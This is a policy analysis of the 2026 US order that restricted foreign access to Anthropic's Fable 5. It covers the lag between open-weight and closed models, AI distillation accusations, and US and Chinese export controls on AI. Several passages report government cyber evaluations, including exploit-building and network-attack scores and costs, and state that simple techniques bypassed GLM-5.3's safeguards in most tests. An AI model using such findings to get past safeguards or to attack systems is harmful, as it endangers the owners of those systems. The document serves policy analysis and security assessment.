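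After its return, Fable 5 accounted for only 6 percent of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic. Ramp attributes this to the price. Tighter usage limits may also have contributed, and so may the new filter, which was added because of the order. A restriction that makes the supervised model more annoying to use could push some programmers towards open models even after the restriction ends. Ramp's figures don't show how many programmers left for that reason.

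### Hedging by firms and governments

A company that keeps a second supplier ready in case of another order may send it hardly any traffic until the first one fails. Usage data can therefore barely change even if thousands of companies have made such plans. Measuring this hedging requires other evidence, such as contracts, budgets and purchasing rules.

Some advisers recommended it. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, told companies to consider export controls when they buy AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers around the world to use open weights so that they could "control their fate". These recommendations don't show what companies did, and Palantir had a commercial interest. The blog cites a Reuters quote from the analyst Poe Zhao, who expected "partial routing, not overnight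 replacement", meaning that developers would add GLM-5.2 to the models they used without dropping the others.

Other customers tried to get the American model back. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued the government to have the order set aside, according to Mayer Brown. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter of 18 June, brought the department questions from Congress. The order provoked organised opposition within a week, much faster than the encryption controls had, but most of these opponents wanted Fable 5 back, not a replacement.

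Foreign governments had more reason to worry than American businesses because the order was aimed at foreigners. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received an earlier Mythos model through Project Glasswing. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told Gordon that governments would reconsider which companies to partner with, and named Mistral, the Canadian company Cohere and Chinese open models as alternatives. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research expected Middle Eastern countries to try to build their own. Both forecasts are plausible, since Farrell and Newman's theory predicts this response when a government uses a chokepoint, but neither describes a decision anyone had made.

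Early reactions differed. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences. Replacing one American supplier with another would give Japan little protection from US restrictions, because OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners on 26 June at the US government's request. In South Korea, Sung Kim, the founder of the AI company Upstage, called for the country to become as self-reliant as possible. The government already had a competition to develop Korean-language models, and Upstage would benefit from more public support.

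Several of the national projects that Graylin and Rosenwasser mention also predate the order. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates both adopted Qwen as a basis for their own models in 2025. These projects show that governments like open Chinese models, but a desire for local-language support, low costs and domestic control was enough to explain that before any American model was withdrawn.

Gordon does not name a government that changed a contract or a budget because of the order, and neither do Graylin and Rosenwasser. They wrote within three weeks of the order, when few governments could have made such changes. A national AI programme that began because of the June 2026 withdrawal might still have produced little by December. The European Commission proposed Galileo in 1999, and the system was still years from operation in 2009.

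## How far open models trail closed ones, and how capability leaks

An order like the one against Anthropic can keep a closed model's capabilities from foreigners only until someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. The time between the two releases, usually called the lag, is therefore the longest delay that restricting a hosted model can cause. If the lag is five months, a government that withdraws a closed model on its release day gains at most five months, and one that acts two months later gains at most three.

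This limit is approximate because researchers measured the lag while most closed models were on sale and foreign developers could test and copy them. The measured lag is therefore evidence about T₀, the date a substitute appears without a restriction. A restriction could lengthen or shorten the lag.

### Current estimates

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, made on 3 December. It uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that keeps scores comparable over time. For each major open model, Raschka counts the days between the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score and the day the open model's weights became public. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, was 64 days behind.

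These figures give a rough estimate of how long the June order could have delayed foreign access to a model as capable as Fable 5. The first closed model to reach K3.1 Pro's score was Fable 5.1, so K3.1 Pro must score higher than the original Fable 5. If the order had stayed in force and Moonshot had kept to the same schedule, foreigners could have downloaded a model with a higher general score than Fable 5 within about five months of Fable 5's release. On 1 December Amazon published Ergo, an American open model whose score no closed model had reached before Fable 5. However, the index measures general ability, while officials were worried about hacking.

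The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. In May 2026, it estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of around three months.

The lag for a single model is less certain than these averages. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). That puts it five to eight months behind. But its confidence interval, 148.4 to 159.3, also includes the score of GPT-5.5, which was released three days later.

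Government testers have concentrated on hacking. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a statistical method from exam marking that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. It judged GLM-5.2, released in June, similar overall to GPT-5.2, which puts it six months behind, and similar at hacking to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which puts it four months behind. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

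Extending such trends is an uncertain way to predict when the lag will disappear. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured in human working time. These lengths doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so at those rates open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla also says the gap "resets every release cycle". In June, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a trend on one index to predict parity on 3 December 2026, but warned that one benchmark might not give the whole picture. On that December date, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind on a different index.

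### Why the lag depends on the test

CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and two closed models from two months earlier, in percent, vary greatly from one test to another:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing bugs in public code (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
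| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The mathematics scores are almost equal because every good model gets close to full marks, so the test can't reveal much of a lag. Developers can also train for a public test, or do so by accident when its questions end up in their training data. GLM-5.2 did much worse relative to the closed models on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, than on the public SWE-Bench Verified. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on a software test of its own, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

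*How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models were roughly four to six months behind closed ones on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide for a government worried about what a model can do with unfamiliar problems.

The gap also depends on the length of the task. On UK AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. UK AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

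A short lag on benchmarks also doesn't guarantee that an open model can do the same work as a closed one. The lag reported in *How far behind are open models?* was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. They think that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, by contrast, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. If so, the practical lag has shortened more than the benchmark lag.

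### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One part of the assessment used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The model must turn each flaw into as powerful an attack as it can, and its score depends on how many milestones it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious milestone, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models reached that milestone for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

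The other part was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best closed models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it six and seven times in ten.

With only ten attempts, the success rates are imprecise, but the average steps and the code-execution results both indicate a large gap. The gap matters less to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, seven attempts give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. UK AISI estimated that a full run on such a network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. On a real network, though, failed attempts could alert the defenders, and the simulated network had no defenders.

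The institutes tested the closed models with their system-level safeguards off, to measure the most they could do. This is the right comparison for a government estimating what a thief would gain from the weights, or what a trusted partner could do with special access. It overstates the gap for an ordinary criminal, because the publicly sold versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

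Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the gap in hacking ability is "real but narrowing". The Kimi K3 assessment is good evidence that the gap is real but weaker evidence that it is narrowing, because closed models were also improving and Kimi K3's overall hacking score rests on ExploitBench alone. UK AISI's comparison of 2025 and 2026 models is better evidence of narrowing.

### Open models since July

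On 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared the open-weight GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners in April, and found that both could build complete exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of the simulated tests but never worked against the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a free competitor look dangerous,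 but others also found GLM-5.3 capable. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used it to build working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each.

GLM-5.3 still trails Mythos Preview. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, before April. Meanwhile, Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A delay of a few months can therefore be valuable if defenders use it.

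American companies have also returned to open models. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) estimated in October that new releases from Meta and the start-up Reflection had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. In Raschka's December figures, the American leader, Ergo, was still about three months behind K3.1 Pro. If companies like Amazon keep publishing such models, an order against American hosted models would leave foreigners with American substitutes as well as Chinese ones.

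### How a capability gets out

A rival can also obtain a closed model's abilities more directly. Stealing the weights yields the whole model without the provider's external filters. An employee can hand over the weights or, less conspicuously, explain the training methods to a competitor. An authorised recipient can pass on the files, as happened with LLaMA. A ban on foreign customers doesn't stop any of this, and it makes the weights more valuable to steal.

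Other routes need only access to the hosted model, sometimes through resellers like the "shadow" services that Zhang and colleagues studied. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes a grey market of such services, known as "transfer stations". It also describes companies that share premium subscriptions among teams of developers. A developer can then use the model's answers for distillation. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the think tank SCSP, cautions that not all of a transfer station's customers are doing this. Many may simply want to use the model.

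### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It later attributed at least 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators linked to Alibaba, according to SCSP. In September, it accused seven China-based laboratories of distilling Claude and described one Alibaba operation of 151 million exchanges (ClawBeat, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026). On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

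The US government supported these accusations. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had used large-scale distillation to target Fable 5 (Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September the security agencies called distillation the core of Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

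The evidence that large-scale copying took place is fairly good, because two competing American companies and government agencies all report it, and Anthropic gives numbers of accounts and exchanges, though outsiders can't check them. The agencies' description of what went into each model is unreliable. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 that September. Claude 3.7, also on the list, came out a month after R1, though it could have contributed to the updated R1 that DeepSeek published in May 2025.

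The best-known reply from industry is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July that Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI also signed. Anthropic did not sign. The letter defends distillation as a normal way to improve models and asks policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. It accepts that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, so OpenAI did not contradict itself by signing it and then accusing Moonshot two months later. Many signatories profit from open models, by selling chips or running the models for customers.

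Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, takes a similar position and would punish the fraud instead of the technique. Fedasiuk also argues that distillation explains less of China's progress than many officials believe. According to Fedasiuk, R1's advance came mainly from a change in DeepSeek's trial-and-error training, and Moonshot developed its own method for coordinating many AI agents.

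### How much distillation could explain

Nobody has published a good estimate of how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure this, and SCSP accepts that benchmark scores can't separate the effect of distillation from that of the companies' own engineering.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much capability leaks. Anthropic attributed at least 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, yet Moonshot has the best open model. A small, well-chosen set of answers can teach a model a great deal, as Alpaca's 52,000 examples did in 2023.

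The security agencies say Moonshot used significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But because of the June order, Fable 5 was on sale for only about 18 of the 37 days between its release and Kimi K3's launch. Moonshot could hardly have trained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch in that time, so Fable 5's answers probably affected only the last stage of training. Moonshot could have copied older Claude models for much longer.

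The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. This would make sense if Claude's safeguards blocked the answers Moonshot needed to copy. But Moonshot may also have given hacking less attention than coding.

Comparing companies gives a very rough range for how much covert distillation shortens the lag. At the low end, Meta was not among the companies accused of it, and Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind, so a well-funded developer can catch up quickly without it. At the high end, Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. If distillation explained that whole difference, it would have removed almost two-thirds of the lag. Neither comparison is fair, because Meta and Amazon have far more computing power than Moonshot and different reasons to publish.

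A reasonable guess is that distillation shortens the lag by one or two months. If the lag is now four months, it would be five or six without distillation, so distillation would be cutting it by between a fifth and a third. The effect could be close to zero for some models and much larger for others. The companies that distill clearly value it. According to SCSP, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

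### What an imitator would lose

If access to a model helps rivals imitate it, selling it widely speeds up the arrival of an open substitute. This counts against the claim that restriction backfires, because a restriction that ended the copying would slow rivals down. If the lag would otherwise grow from four months to five or six, rivals would have to work 25 to 50 percent faster to keep to their old schedule. The restriction would backfire only if it led them to speed up by more than that.

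Such an increase is possible. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese companies spent 49 percent more on research after the 2007 controls. But when chips are scarce, more spending does not speed up work by the same proportion. Those companies also made very different products.

A restriction may also fail to stop the copying. Anthropic says the laboratories collected their millions of exchanges when it already barred access from China. A wider ban might stop only ordinary customers, and a ban that does only that is the most likely to backfire. Limiting a model to a few known partners should work better, because an imitator couldn't hide among millions of users.

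Restricting access to a model does less to prevent copying when other companies sell similar ones. Chinese laboratories probably had few chances to copy Mythos Preview. But OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale the same month, and UK AISI counted both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. The security agencies say that Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026, shortly before it released GLM-5.3.

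## How long access restrictions on AI models last

For about five years, export rules made American companies sell browsers with weaker encryption to foreigners. No US government limit on access to an AI model has yet lasted nearly that long. Companies' limits on their own models have lasted longer than the government's, but some people they exclude get access anyway.

### The limits tried so far

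The US government first tried to control trained models by law with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. It required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The rule exempted any model whose weights the developer had published, so a company could avoid the licence by making its weights available to everyone, including the countries that officials most wanted to exclude.

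The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, and Cheung and Wang note that no other control on weights replaced it. Officials said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Because the rule never took effect, it can't show whether such controls work. Its withdrawal suggests that commercial and diplomatic objections can end a control even without a foreign substitute or a court ruling.

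Companies' bans on particular countries have lasted longer. OpenAI began blocking requests from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic, which already refused customers in China, extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half Chinese-owned. Companies can keep these bans fairly easily because the people excluded have little influence in Washington, and because the companies want to protect their models from imitators. But the bans are hard to enforce. Chinese laboratories allegedly collected millions of answers from Anthropic's models when its ban was already in place.

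OpenAI took almost nine months to release GPT-2 in full. Limits on newer models have been shorter. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Other customers waited about two months, until Anthropic put Fable 5, a newer model with strong safeguards, on general sale. People who wanted similar hacking ability without reliable safeguards waited between four and five months, until Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which is somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview. Z.ai had held back those weights for a planned two weeks of safety work. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first, at the government's request, and widened access later.

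There is no good evidence that a rival's product forced any of these companies to widen access in 2026. They had built the models to sell or publish, and a temporary limit gave them time to test safeguards or let defenders use the models first. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also ended after 18 days with no substitute for either model available. By then, Anthropic had built a new filter and promised the government earlier access to its future models.

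### Licensing in practice

That promise was in line with an executive order of June 2026, which called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But the Commerce Department had just shut down one company's newest models, so its competitors had good reason to treat government requests as mandatory. In October an analysis in Lawfare described the result as a "de facto" licensing system.

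The legal basis for compelling companies to restrict access is uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that if the June order controlled the models themselves, the department was treating an AI model as controlled technology for the first time. The diffusion rule had covered only model weights. The department can avoid a court test of its broader theory through an informal arrangement, as long as companies cooperate.

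The arrangement's informality may help it last. Opponents of the diffusion rule had a published text to criticise and a deadline for defeating it, whereas The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the new framework. Software companies in the 1990s kept their complaints private because they depended on the officials who granted licences, and AI developers now have a similar incentive. But the informality would also make it easy for a future administration to abandon the arrangement.

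### China's draft controls

For most of this period, anyone who wanted a strong model outside Washington's control could download a Chinese one. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. The talks may have covered both open and closed models, according to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm. Officials also considered making it an offence under the National Security Law to steal or leak Chinese AI technology.

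Later that month the Financial Times reported a more specific proposal, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). It would have let foreigners keep using the best Chinese models online but stopped them from downloading the weights. This would have ended the supply of new open substitutes while letting Chinese companies keep their paying customers abroad. Companies warned the ministry that tighter controls could slow innovation and make it harder to compete.

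Chinese legal scholars had been working on a compromise that Cheung and Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, call "tiered governance". Chen Bing of Nankai University set out one version at a meeting that China's Supreme People's Court held in May. Under his version, developers of basic open models would only have to file paperwork, while developers of frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment. Technology central to national security would normally stay unpublished.

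The draft that followed on 16 October is milder than the July proposal. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control catalogue, which bans the export of some technologies and restricts a longer list of others (CSET, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, 2025). According to Rong's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), a large model's core technology would be restricted if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations (the same threshold as in the American diffusion rule), had at least 2 trillion parameters, or performed among the world's top ten. The draft would also restrict the export of models trained on what the state calls "important data" and ban the export of those trained on "core data".

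Foreigners could still use restricted models through apps, websites and APIs. The controls would not cover technology that is already public. A company that wanted to publish a restricted model would need a licence, but a ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that officials would grant it automatically, almost as soon as the company applied (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). The controls would mainly affect companies that installed an unpublished model on a customer's servers abroad, licensed their technology to a foreign firm or came under foreign ownership.

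Rong connects this last concern to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026. If Rong is right, the draft is aimed more at foreign takeovers of Chinese technology than at foreign downloads.

Officials could still use the draft to stop publication. Once companies have to apply before they publish, officials would know about releases in advance and would only have to stop approving applications automatically. Hogue-Spears argues in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* that Beijing would have to add very little to its existing compliance system to control a model as capable as Mythos. The draft would also ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict technology for finding vulnerabilities.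 Officials might apply these categories to a general model that is very good at hacking, although the spokesperson's emphasis on openness suggests they don't yet intend to.

Companies have had to register certain technology transfers since the day the ministry published the draft. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration within a week. MiniMax's registration covers some models it has not yet released, according to Cailian Press's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026). Public comments closed on 15 November, and by early December the ministry had not published a final version. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* dates the draft of the previous revision to 2 January 2025. That revision became final in July 2025. On a similar timetable, the AI controls would take effect in late April 2027.

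### When the supplier of substitutes also restricts

The backfire argument depends on customers replacing a lost American model with one that nobody can withdraw. If the Chinese government stopped the country's companies from publishing model weights, those customers could still move to a model hosted by a Chinese company, but the company could monitor them and the government could cut them off. An American restriction might then send customers to a rival power without causing the harm critics usually predict, the spread of uncontrolled models. The US government might dislike losing customers to a rival just as much.

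Raschka's December lags, 64 days for Moonshot's K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, give a rough idea of what a complete Chinese ban would do. Without Chinese releases, an open substitute might have taken nearly six months to appear instead of about two. The difference could shrink if Amazon and Meta tried harder to win the customers Chinese companies had left behind, or grow if American developers could no longer learn from Chinese models.

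A ban would come too late for weights that are already public. Rong lists Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max among the models above the draft's limit of 2 trillion parameters, but the draft exempts versions that developers have already published. Even without that exemption, Beijing could not erase copies on computers abroad. Those copies would gradually fall behind new closed models, but a well-funded group elsewhere could keep improving them, as Z.ai did when it turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.

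The June order probably didn't start the process that led to Beijing's controls. Chen had proposed his tiers in May, and Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈："中国AI禁令"是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says that officials began preparing the draft in the first half of the year. The order may have sped up the process, though. Reuters reported the ministry's talks less than four weeks after it, and the ministry noted that other major economies already had such controls, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). If the order did speed up the controls, it also made open substitutes less secure, the opposite of what the backfire argument predicts.

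### The dispute over limiting open weights

After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, reports emerged that some US officials wanted to stop American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026). The next day Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share the open letter that Microsoft and others had signed. PPC Land counts 77 organisations among the signatories.

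The letter compares open weights to the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. It argues that open weights strengthen competition, give customers more control and help people develop safeguards, and that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. The July intrusion at Hugging Face, where the defenders had to use an open model, supports the last point.

Some critics accused Anthropic, which had not signed, of wanting a ban to protect its own sales. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated one. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He most feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than America's and use them for war or repression. He argued that such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret, whether or not American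 companies used the published ones. He also feared that criminals would use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, but thought a ban on business use would not stop most of them, since few are legitimate American businesses.

Amodei proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claims about safeguards and defenders. He argued that an attacker might be able to weaponise a virus quickly, while a vaccine would take years to make and distribute. He wanted to settle such questions by testing. He admitted that testing would be effective only if it were worldwide, which would require China's cooperation.

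The investor David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, complained that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks's objection has merit because a slow testing office could delay every new model, but it is weaker if the tests exempt less capable models, as Amodei proposed, and cover only a few developers a year.

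Yuyuan Tantian objects to leaving safety to a few leading companies. It argues that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips but testing one takes far fewer, so open weights let many more researchers find problems. This is a good argument for letting outsiders examine models, but what they learn from published weights can't protect anyone from an attacker who has already downloaded them. An engineer at Zhipu defended publication differently, telling Cheung and Wang that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's security. That may be true of a national emergency, but hacking needs much less computing power, as the $1,000 Firefox attacks built with GLM-5.3 show.

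Amodei's proposal would probably be harder on open models than his statement suggests. If a test measured how much harm users could do in practice, a very capable open model would often fail where an equally capable hosted one passed, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards. Amodei mentions research on training methods that might narrow this gap by making open models safer. Until such methods work, a government that blocked failing models would in effect be restricting the most capable open ones. Anthropic would benefit commercially from that, just as Nvidia and the cloud companies benefit from open models.

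### The forces that ended the encryption controls

Foreign substitutes permanently weakened the encryption controls, because a good cipher stays secure for decades. A foreigner who bought a strong encryption program in 1998 did not need a better American one in 1999. An AI model that matches the best available in spring can be well behind by winter, so each new closed model reopens the gap between restricted models and their substitutes. Foreign availability may therefore make the restriction on any one AI model pointless within months without ending the practice of restricting new models.

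The software industry was also more united in the 1990s than the AI industry is now, because nearly every American software company wanted to sell strong encryption abroad. Chipmakers and cloud providers gain when anyone can run an open model, while companies that sell access to closed models might gain from limits on their free competitors. But they share an interest in avoiding orders like the one in June, which hurt Anthropic's revenue growth. Chinese companies seem to have had some success with similar objections. Lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the October draft, which dropped the proposed limit on downloads, reflected many of the companies' concerns.

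Courts will probably matter less for restrictions on AI models than they did for the encryption rules. Bernstein's case against those rules lasted years and produced rulings while they were still in force. The order against Anthropic ended after 18 days, before any court could decide whether access to a model counts as an export. Other restrictions that last only a few weeks may also end without a ruling, and a company that has accepted limits voluntarily has little to challenge. Customers have a weaker free-speech claim than programmers who want to publish code. Courts are more likely to matter if the government tries to stop an American developer from publishing a model's weights.

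Allied cooperation is weak, as it was for encryption. The June order cut off allies too, which gave them little reason to help enforce the next one. Washington and Beijing are also competing to supply other countries. According to Cheung and Wang, 29 countries joined a new Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation in July, and the October draft offers the organisation's members easier terms. However, both governments now worry about hacking by advanced AI, and in September they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Each might limit the most dangerous models to protect itself, which could restrict supply more effectively than the Wassenaar agreement did, even without a treaty.

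Security agencies relented on encryption after the failure of key recovery, which was meant to keep messages readable to them. With a hosted model, the provider can see and record requests, so officials can allow it on the market and still have someone watching for misuse. This makes it easier to lift a restriction on a hosted model, as the Commerce Department did in June. Nobody can monitor the use of published weights in this way, so officials may be more reluctant to lift restrictions on them, if they ever impose any.

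Training a frontier model costs so much that only a few companies can do it. Officials can call those companies to a meeting, as China's commerce ministry did, whereas they could not find and persuade every programmer capable of writing something like PGP. Restrictions are easier to impose and maintain when there are few developers, though one company can still undo them by publishing its model.

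US officials could not disable copies of the encryption program PGP that were already abroad. Anthropic, by contrast, shut down Fable 5 everywhere on the evening it received the order, and restored it just as easily when the department reversed its decision. Officials can therefore withdraw a hosted model on weak evidence and correct the mistake later, whereas publishing a model's weights is irreversible. This makes further short restrictions likely. Customers can't know in advance whether a restriction will be short, so a business that depends on a model may pay for a substitute even if most withdrawals last only a few weeks.
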